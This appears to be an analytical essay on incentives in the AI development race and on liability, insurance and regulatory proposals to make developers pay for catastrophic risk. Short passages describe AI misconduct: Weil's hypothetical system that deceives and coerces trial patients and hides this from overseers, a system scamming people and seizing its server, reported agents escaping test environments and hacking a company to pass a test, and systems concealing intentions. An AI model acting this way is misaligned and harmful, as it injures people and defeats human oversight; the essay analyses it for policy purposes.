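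Outsiders are also at risk if the race is a disagreement, as Barnett describes it. Suppose everyone would accept a 20 percent risk, the true risk is 25 percent, and five companies honestly estimate it at 10, 18, 25, 32 and 40 percent. Their average estimate is right, but the two most optimistic companies go ahead anyway, and either one can kill everybody. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. Barnett replies that it does harm mainly when a project is bad, and that having several independent developers can keep one pessimist from blocking a good project. That's true, but the company with the lowest estimate then decides for everyone, and with more companies the lowest estimate will tend to be further from the truth. Outsiders can therefore be harmed by a developer's mistake even though the developer had every reason to estimate the risk correctly.

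Shared danger may deter rivals more effectively before a race than during one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two rivals can both hold back, and neither gains by going ahead alone, provided that the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The rivals choose before the race begins, when neither can yet assume that the other will go ahead.

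### Catastrophes that leaders would survive

In an extinction, the threat of losing equity adds little to a company leader's fear of death, since the leader would not be alive to miss the money. In a smaller catastrophe, the leader will probably survive, and the loss of equity becomes the main deterrent.

Suppose again that dying is a loss of 4 units, and that a new model is worth 0.001 units to each member of the public and 0.101 to the leader who releases it. If a failure would kill everyone, the public should accept a risk of 0.025 percent, and the leader would accept 2.5 percent. If a failure would instead start a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred, each person's expected loss would be 0.04 units. The public should then accept a risk of 2.4 percent, but a leader who was as likely to die as anyone else would accept 72 percent. If early warning and good doctors halved the leader's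 chance of dying, the leader would accept 83 percent.

These numbers cover only the fear of death, which adds little deterrence when most people survive. They leave out lawsuits, losses on shares and a ruined career, all of which would make the leader more careful. In the $5 trillion cyberattack, the fear of death would add almost nothing, because the attack would be unlikely to kill anyone who runs the company. Its leaders would weigh their gains against the risk to their shares, jobs and reputations.

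## The view that each developer counts only the risk it adds

Barnett's case depends on leaders' fear of dying in a catastrophe. Carl Shulman, a researcher who co-wrote an early mathematical model of an AI race, replied that a leader who expects rivals to build dangerous AI faces that danger even if their own company holds back. The leader therefore weighs only the added risk, which is how much their company raises the total chance of catastrophe, given what its rivals do.

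But the benefits of being slightly ahead can be very large. Shulman gives the example of a company whose models are a few months behind. It loses money selling access to them while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent, so it may have to catch up or go bankrupt. Some leaders care more about who will hold power than about profit. In Shulman's account, Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. Leaders who would die in a catastrophe whichever company caused it may accept a bit more risk for better odds of winning.

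### How the added risk shrinks

Suppose a rival's system has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a developer's own system, if launched as well, has an independent 5 percent chance. Humanity survives only if both systems turn out to be safe, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 percent. Launching the second system therefore raises the total risk from 20 to 24 percent. It adds 4 percentage points and not 5, because in the remaining cases the rival's system would have killed everyone anyway. In general,

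> added risk = own risk × (1 − rivals' risk)

| Rivals' risk | Risk added by a 5% system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 5% |
| 20% | 4 points | 24% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 52.5% |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 90.5% |

When many developers each count only the risk they add, most of the total risk can go uncounted. If ten developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. Given the risk from the other nine, each developer adds only 2.7 percentage points, so the ten additions sum to 27 points. No developer counts the other 62 points, which are the cases where two or more systems fail.

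Counting only the added risk can lead developers to accept a total risk that none would choose alone. Suppose two leaders each have a system with a 40 percent risk of causing extinction, and each would accept up to a 30 percent chance of death for the money and fame they would enjoy before any disaster. Neither would launch alone, because 40 percent is above that limit. But if each expects the other to launch, launching a second system adds only 24 percentage points, so both go ahead and the total risk is 64 percent.

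The example works only if the leaders collect their rewards before any catastrophe. If they have to survive to enjoy them, a dangerous rival reduces the chance of the reward and the risk each leader adds by the same proportion, so each leader decides exactly as they would alone.

Competition can still push developers to take more risk, because each also wants to avoid falling behind. Suppose two developers are tied, and the head of each would accept a 3 percent chance of death to get ahead or to catch up. One skips some safety tests, which adds a 2 percent chance of extinction, and takes the lead. The other then skips the same tests to catch up, which adds another 2 percent. After five such rounds, the chance of extinction is 18 percent and neither is ahead. A developer without rivals would not have skipped any tests.

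Shulman thinks disagreement about the danger makes this worse. The least worried developer moves fastest, and the risk it actually creates becomes the baseline for everyone else. More worried competitors then count only the risk they add.

### Racing to be first

Shulman had helped to model such a race twelve years before his exchange with Barnett. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

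Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team can escape a disaster, so they all have the personal stake that Barnett says real leaders have. The only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. All the risk in the model therefore comes from competition.

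In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1 ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

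> *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this is above 1

The number of teams matters here for much the same reason as in Shulman's later argument. With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster, so it takes more shortcuts.

The other two cases give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut safety the most. If everyone's capability is public, the top team cuts safety just enough that the runner-up would rather lose than take the extra risk needed to overtake it. The narrower its lead, the more it cuts safety and the more likely a disaster becomes. The table shows the probability of disaster under the paper's formulas when *μ* is 1, which means that dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

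| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more than shortcuts. Having fewer teams usually helps too. The one exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

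Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. That result may not carry over to real developers, because the teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. Companies that release new models every few months can watch their rivals and adjust.

### When every developer shares the disaster

Researchers have more recently modeled how far the prospect of a shared disaster restrains the companies that might cause it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the same total is split among more firms. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists who developed the model, explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.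 A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the added risk is zero because if one of the two rivals waits, the other launches an equally dangerous system. Suppose that launching costs $9 billion and that the system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost each rival $1 trillion. Each rival then has an expected loss of $100 billion from a catastrophe whether it launches or waits. It therefore launches if the prize is worth more than $10 billion, since a 90 percent chance of winning $10 billion is worth $9 billion, the cost of launching.

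A company with no rival would launch only for a prize above $121 billion, and a planner who counted both rivals' losses would want at least $232 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, both figures would rise nearly tenfold, but the racing companies would still launch for $10 billion.

This result depends on the rival being certain to launch. In this kind of race, a possible loss deters a company only if waiting would make it less likely. If there were a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, launching would add 1 percentage point of risk, at an expected cost of $10 billion, and the company would want a prize of at least $21 billion. A $100 billion penalty that fell only on the company responsible for the catastrophe would have the same effect.

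A company that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own risk at 10 percent and the rival's at 20 percent, launching first cuts its expected loss from a catastrophe by $100 billion, so it would spend the $9 billion even if there were no prize. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest motive to race. In 2019, Askell and colleagues described an extreme case in which a company releases a system it considers worse than nothing because it expects its rival's to be even worse.

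The threat of a shared disaster restrains companies more when they can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, they race. When it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to slow down.

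Because these firms care only about profits, the risk may have to be very high before they prefer to slow down together. Suppose profits would grow by 40 percent a year if both firms raced and by 20 percent if both kept pace with safety research. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant risk, the firms do better by slowing down together only if that risk is above roughly 20 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, both would prefer to race, though few other people would want them to.

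Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted some of society's losses. Leaders' fear of death should have a similar effect, so it supports Barnett's argument more here than in a race where the rival always launches.

Restraint is also harder to sustain if the firms can hide their most advanced models for a while, because each can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine a case in which stopping is permanent and each firm, once the risk is high, wants to stop only if its rival does. If each sees at once when the other stops, they don't go past the point where one more step would put more of their future profits at risk than it could add. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same thing happens if each firm strongly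 suspects that the other will never stop.

Information about rivals therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. A company has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but it has a reason to stop if it can see that the rival has stopped.

### If the rival might stop

Added risk depends on what the rival does, so a promise to hold back can change it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a condition for such a promise to last. If the rival has paused, a developer should pause too whenever its expected loss from extinction is larger than its expected gain from winning. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, it should pause at any extinction risk above 10 percent. But if the rival is building, pausing leaves the risk unchanged and gives up the chance of winning, so the developer should build.

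Above the 10 percent threshold, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both sides build and one in which both pause, and both sides prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would build even if it knew the other had paused. The difference matters for policy because in a stag hunt the two sides mainly need a way to check on each other, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to punish cheating.

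Leaders may not value winning and extinction in that ratio. A leader who expects AI to save them from dying of old age might think winning is nearly as good as extinction is bad, and would then break the agreement at any risk below about 50 percent.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025. They found that at least six, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explicitly or implicitly compared risk with that from competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if the overall risk did not meaningfully rise,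 and it would stay more protective than the rival.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer. The company's first policy, in 2023, allowed for an exception on these grounds only in an extreme emergency.

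This view has some merit. Shulman himself opposes a unilateral American pause, because it would let other countries catch up and leave less time for safety work when the danger is greatest. But he also warns that self-serving bias plays a part when leaders judge their competitors to be at least as dangerous as themselves. The belief lets a company do what it already wanted to do, and at most one company can be right that it is the safest.

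How much risk a developer adds is also hard to check. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some of their safeguards secret, so a rival may underestimate them and weaken its own for no good reason. Even a correct comparison can miss part of the risk. Some harms grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, and criminals can combine two models to do what neither could do alone. One company that lowers its safeguards could lead many others to do the same at once, or companies could each make small reductions that nobody notices until they add up.

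A developer may also make its rivals more dangerous. Suppose the developer with the 5 percent system pressures its rival into cutting its testing short, which raises the rival's risk from 20 to 25 percent. The total risk is then nearly 29 percent. The developer has added almost 9 points, more than twice what it would calculate by treating the rival's risk as fixed. Holding back can have the opposite effect. Dziuda and her coauthors find that when one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

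A developer that sincerely wants everyone to hold back should at least be willing to hold back if the others do. Anthropic has made commitments of this kind, which apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standards. They require little of the company until then, so they are only weak evidence of what it would do at that point.

### Does competition change the pace by much?

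Barnett accepts that competition speeds up AI but doubts that it makes the current pace much too fast, partly because other forces slow it down, including export controls, tariffs and perhaps future regulation. Politicians get the credit for imposing these measures, while the losses from slower progress are spread across the whole world. If he is right, their incentive to slow AI too much offsets some of the competitive pressure to go too fast.

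Even if the two pressures cancelled out in their effect on speed, AI could still be too dangerous, because competition also leads developers to spend less on safety. A tariff on computer chips does not reverse that. In the model by Dziuda and her coauthors, taking resources away from firms can increase the risk when there are only a few of them, because it also leaves them less to spend on safety.

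Barnett's and Shulman's views are closer than they may seem. Shulman doesn't think most AI companies would want an indefinite ban even if they had no competitors. He thinks that without commercial and geopolitical competition, most leaders who believe they may build AGI would take a year or two for safety work as they approached it.

The value of that delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Lost economic growth would raise that threshold somewhat. The current pace is about right, as Barnett believes, only if an extra year of safety work would achieve very little.

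## The view that liability law can make developers pay

Grace, Barnett and Shulman argue about what developers stand to lose under roughly the current law. Weil wants to change the law so that developers pay for the catastrophes they risk, not just for those that happen. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes combining strict liability, punitive damages after near misses, and compulsory insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still defending the plan in 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026).

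### Liability without proof of carelessness

Tort law lets people sue over harm that isn't a breach of contract, such as an injury in a car crash. Most victims have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil explains that this is hard with AI because nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a victim may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken.

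Courts also ask a narrow question in negligence cases. If someone driving alone in an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court might examine how a developer tested its model, but it would rarely ask whether the developer should have built the model at all. Product liability runs into the same difficulty, though it sounds stricter, because someone who blames a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

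Weil prefers strict liability, which American courts already apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning those that remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Judges could apply it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems without a new statute. Weil considers this a fairly modest step, but he doesn't expect judges to take it while they regard AI as ordinary software.

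Even then, a company worth $1 trillion could lose only 20 percent of the cost of a $5 trillion cyberattack.

### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil proposes to collect the money earlier, after a near miss. In a near miss, an AI system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but in a way that suggests the outcome could have been far worse. The court would add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that the developer risked.

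His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. This is the same system as in Weil's earlier example. It risked a catastrophe with an expected cost of $2 billion, so the court awards each of the hundred patients another $20 million.

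In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for dividing this money among victims:

> *S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*S* is one victim's punitive damages, and *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages. *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm of the kind a company can pay for. *E*ₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average of this figure across all the harms.

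Suppose the same system also causes $10 million of damage through ordinary software bugs. *E*ₚ is 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the victims of the bugs, so the average is 0.6. The patients receive about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion and the victims of the bugs receive $333 million, so the developer pays most for the failures that most resemble the early stages of a catastrophe.

Weil would have the jury estimate *N* as a reasonable developer would have done when it trained or deployed the system, using what the company knew or should have known. The jury would not raise the estimate just because something went wrong. Victims would not have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, as they do now under US law. Weil would also have damages include the value a dead person's life had to that person, which American courts mostly leave out. He considers sending part of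 the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, because otherwise a patient with a $100,000 injury would receive $20.1 million.

### How common near misses have to be

In the clinical trial example, the company pays the $2 billion only if a near miss happens. If, at launch, there was a 10 percent chance of a near miss, the company's expected payment was $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference.

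Weil's formula can produce either figure. He defines *C*ₜ as expected harm, which here would be $1 million (a 10 percent chance of $10 million), and the award is then $20 billion. But he also says that estimating *C*ₜ is mostly a matter of finding out how much harm the system actually did. That would be $10 million, and the award would be $2 billion. Only the larger award charges the developer in full:

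> total punitive award = chance of catastrophe × its cost ÷ chance of a near miss

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell recommended much the same rule for wrongdoers who often avoid being sued. If victims sue in one case out of ten, the defendant in that case should pay ten times the harm.

Dividing by the chance of a near miss also makes the rule harder to game. Suppose a developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% without making a catastrophe any less likely. With a fixed award of $2 billion, its expected payment would fall from $200 million to $20 million. Under the rule above, the award would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion, and the expected payment would stay at $2 billion.

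The award still can't exceed what the company and its insurers can pay. Weil assumes a limit of $1 trillion in his paper, although he told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. The table shows how likely near misses would have to be, compared with the catastrophe, for a $1 trillion award to cover the whole risk.

| Catastrophe | Total cost | How many times as likely near misses must be |
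|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on several countries | $5 trillion | 5 |
| Pandemic as costly as COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 16 |
| Extinction, at $1 million per life | $8.2 quadrillion | 8,200 |
| Extinction, at $10 million per life | $82 quadrillion | 82,000 |

The first two rows seem achievable, since most kinds of disaster have far more than five close calls for each full-scale event. But because the probability of a near miss can't exceed 100 percent, a single $1 trillion award can cover an extinction risk of at most 1 in 82,000. Weil's example is a system with a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction, an expected loss of $82 billion. The plan could charge for all of that if the system had at least an 8.2 percent chance of a near miss. For a system with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, it could charge for only a small fraction of the expected loss.

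Weil's plan could still deter the company. Suppose a system has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing extinction and a 50 percent chance of a near miss. Without the plan, the expected loss from extinction for shareholders of a $1 trillion company would be $500 million. The plan would add an expected loss of $500 billion from near misses. That is only 1.2 percent of the world's expected loss, but it would be enough to stop most launches.

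Once the award is more than the company can pay, the formula no longer prevents the company from gaming the rule. The full award in this case would be $82 trillion. Halving the risk of extinction would reduce it to $41 trillion, which would still bankrupt the company. Halving the chance of a near miss would save the company an expected $250 billion, whether or not extinction became any less likely.

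### Dangers that give no warning

Weil accepts that his plan depends on near misses. He points out that it doesn't need many, because companies respond to the awards they expect as well as those they have already paid. If the rule worked perfectly, developers would be so careful that courts would never have to apply it.

On AXRP, he gives two reasons to expect near misses. Some systems will have narrow or short-term goals, like the one in the clinical trial, which might have no reason to avoid getting caught once it has its results. Others may try something much more ambitious and fail. A system might scam people online to build up resources and take over its server before somebody shuts it down. But he worries that developers could fix the smaller failures without fixing whatever would cause a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he says that the plan would not work for risks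 that are unlikely to produce a warning.

Events in 2026 give him some support. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes AI agents that broke out of testing environments and infiltrated other companies, and others that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass a test. So today's systems do misbehave in ways people notice. But a more capable system might hide its intentions until it was likely to succeed, and these incidents don't show how often that would happen.

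### Could a court do the calculation?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to the plan. The plan would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way, which might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Harms that go along with catastrophic risk might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection between those harms and the risk case by case, with incomplete information and erratic results. The signal to developers would be so noisy that they might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

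The due process problem is serious because judges dislike punitive damages that are many times the victim's actual loss. In the clinical trial, they are 200 times that loss. If the jury instead found a 1 in 1 million risk of extinction, at $10 million per life, they would be 8,200 times that loss. Weil replies that a statute could help by warning companies in advance. He doesn't count on judges to make the change themselves, because they have ignored Polinsky and Shavell's similar advice for decades.

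He suggests estimating *N* by testing the model for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, experts would estimate the chance that the model is able to take it, the chance that it would do so if able, and the damage, then multiply the three together. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being able to carry out a $1 trillion attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so if able, that route adds $100 million. The total for the routes they identify is a minimum, because they will have missed some.

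Insurers already do something similar for terrorism. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks, and he wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That might work for an attack on a power grid. It would help less with extinction, where the main dispute is over the probability. If the victims' expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and the company's expert at 1 in 100 million, *N* is $8.2 trillion by the first estimate and $820 million by the second.

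Weil thinks juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average. That holds only for awards the company can pay. Suppose the correct award against a $1 trillion company is $1 trillion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 billion or $1.8 trillion. The average award is correct, but the company would pay $200 billion in one case and $1 trillion in the other, an average of $600 billion.

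### Other ways to divide the bill

Several researchers have proposed other ways to make the industry pay. The table compares their effects on a company worth $1 trillion, assuming it has four rivals of the same size.

| Rule | Company's share of a $5 trillion attack it causes | Share of an extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 20% | No change |
| Punitive damages in near misses | Up to 100%, if near misses are 5 times as likely | 1.2%, if near misses are 1,000 times as likely |
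| Fee based on the risk | 100%, if the estimate is right | 100%, if the company can afford the fee |
| Liability capped at $200 billion | 4% | No change |
| Rivals pay what the company can't | 20%, and rivals pay the other 80% | No change |

Trout proposes that the government promise to cover the largest disasters and charge developers a fee before every big training run. The fee would equal the expected damage, so a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would mean a fee of $2 billion. This works like liability for a near miss that is certain to happen. A $1 trillion company could afford the fee for an extinction risk of up to 1 in 82,000. Above that, it could not pay and so could not train the model. Under Weil's plan, it could train the model anyway and hope to avoid a near miss.

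Somebody would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, with a method known as the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Respondents who expect most others to answer honestly can expect to earn the most by doing the same. The government would ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so that the developer couldn't use them to lower it. The survey could draw out what experts believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong because the event has never happened.

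In an interview with AXRP, Weil objects to taxing AI risk because nobody has a good way to measure it in advance. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks. A government that could measure the danger precisely could simply decide which models to allow. He expects a jury to know more, because it would be considering a particular system that had already failed in a particular way.

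For catastrophes that insurers could still cover, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. Only the developer would be liable, not the businesses that use its model, and it would have to pay even if it was not at fault. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap does no harm if it is well above what the company could pay anyway, and that raising it much beyond $200 billion would probably make companies do less without making them more careful.

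That figure is out of date, because Anthropic was worth almost nine times as much after its first day of trading in November 2026. A $200 billion cap would now protect such a company from most of what it could lose, so the company would bear less of the cost than under ordinary strict liability.

Insurance might make up for some of this by giving an outsider a reason to inspect the company. The main American nuclear insurer sends specialized engineers to examine power plants. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and one of the industry's mutual insurers requires its members to join. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout expects AI insurers to take a similar interest, because they would have too few past disasters to rely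 on statistics.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what US nuclear companies owe after an accident and requires them to buy insurance up to the limit. The public bears the risk of damage above that limit. Each plant's fee for the government's part of the scheme depended on its maximum power output, so, as Trout notes, an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely. Weil rejects the Act as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst disasters themselves.

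In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might include their computing power and AI revenue. In the $5 trillion attack, the victims would be compensated in full, and all five companies would go bankrupt.

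The company that caused the attack would lose no more than before, but its rivals would have a reason to watch it, share safety tools with it and press it to accept audits. Friedman would make the company spend everything it has first, to keep it from relying on its rivals' money. He also considers having rivals pay sooner if the company is worth saving, perhaps because it is close to a breakthrough in safety. If rivals started paying after the first $500 billion, the company's own share would drop from 20 to 10 percent.

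Making rivals share the damages could backfire in the kind of race Shulman describes. Suppose a developer can launch a system with a 1 percent chance of causing the attack, and a rival will launch an equally dangerous one if it doesn't. Under ordinary strict liability, launching costs the developer an expected $10 billion in damages and waiting costs it nothing. If rivals share the damages, its expected loss is $10 billion whether it launches or waits, so liability gives it no reason to wait. Friedman's plan would therefore work only if the companies could restrain each other.

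The companies could also insure each other through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Large American law firms already do this. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for joint safety research. It would add little new money, because the members themselves would fund it. If five companies each put in $20 billion, the fund would cover 2 percent of the $5 trillion attack. A mutual would therefore have to prove its worth by preventing disasters, which it could do only if its members let it penalize or refuse to insure one of their own.

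### Should regulation come first?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI directly. They doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms, and they worry that judges will develop it too slowly to keep up with the technology. Some developers may also underestimate the danger and continue regardless of what they might owe. Strict liability could hold back useful innovation.

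Weil agrees that judges are too slow and wants legislatures to settle the rules in advance. He would deal with overconfident developers by making insurance compulsory. A company whose leaders dismiss the danger would still have to convince an insurer to cover it, or raise enough spare capital to insure itself, before it could deploy a model. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, he would rather subsidize those benefits directly than let companies ignore the harm.

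His best argument is that developers know more than the regulators who have to decide which precautions to require. A company that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, or to wait six months for better safety tools. A negligence rule doesn't provide this incentive, because it requires only precautions that are already well established.

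Weil also says that regulators must estimate the same risks as juries, but they can often use a much rougher estimate. Suppose a $50 million precaution would halve the risk of extinction. If extinction is valued as a loss of $82 quadrillion, the precaution is worth the money when the risk is above 1 in 820 million. The two experts who disagreed by a factor of 10,000 about the punitive damages would both recommend it. The regulator's difficulty is knowing that such a precaution exists.

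Liability has other limits, several of which Weil lists himself. Developers could move to countries with weaker laws. Lawsuits have little influence on government officials, so they would matter less if a state took over the leading AI projects. A company that publishes a powerful model may push its rivals to hurry, but no court would hold it responsible when one of those rivals causes a disaster. Safety research benefits every developer, so each has too little reason to fund it, even if liable for its own accidents.

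Weil's case is strongest for disasters that would cost up to a few trillion dollars and are likely to come with some warning. For extinction, van der Merwe and his coauthors have the better argument, since a regulator can stop a project before any near miss occurs. The two approaches can also work together. Weil suggests that regulators could decide how much insurance a model needs, based on the worst harm it could plausibly do. But if they required $1 trillion of coverage and insurers would sell only $10 billion, the requirement would amount to a ban for most developers.

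### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration has moved toward liability, but not toward Weil's version of it. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies would get no exemption from liability (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he described a hypothetical laboratory that admitted to a 10 percent chance of extinction and asked to be freed from liability, and he said the government would refuse (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The example is a poor fit for liability, because nobody could sue after extinction.

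By October, liability had become central to the administration's approach to AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

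Existing law may not be enough to make developers pay. Courts have few precedents for deciding how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the business using the model should pay. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil told Bloomberg there may be nobody to hold liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

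Members of Congress have proposed several changes to liability law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue over harm from AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

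The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would apply strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when all the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Strict liability would remove that obstacle, but a company is least able to pay after a catastrophe, which is why Weil wants to make companies pay after near misses.

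Federal legislation could also weaken liability. Most American tort law is state law, and a House draft would override state laws on model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that pairs new federal liability for developers with limits on state AI rules. Whether such a law would block ordinary lawsuits depends on its wording. Weil wants any new AI regulation to include a savings clause, which states that the statute preserves people's right to sue.

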